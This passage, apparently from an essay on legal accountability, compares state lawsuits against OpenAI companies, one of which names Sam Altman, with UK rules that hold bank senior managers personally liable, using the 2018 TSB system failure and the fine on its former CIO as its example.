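Naming an individual should not let the organisation escape responsibility. California's complaint names no executive, but it leaves room to add defendants the state has not yet identified. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June in a separate case about harm to consumers, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside several OpenAI companies. A company can treat a fine as a business expense more easily than a person can, but a person rarely has enough money to compensate everyone harmed.

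British regulators can hold both a bank and its senior managers responsible for a failure. Since 2016 senior managers at banks have had written statements of what they are responsible for, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not get at their money. TSB had to compensate its customers, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had been responsible for overseeing the supplier that built the system, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly.
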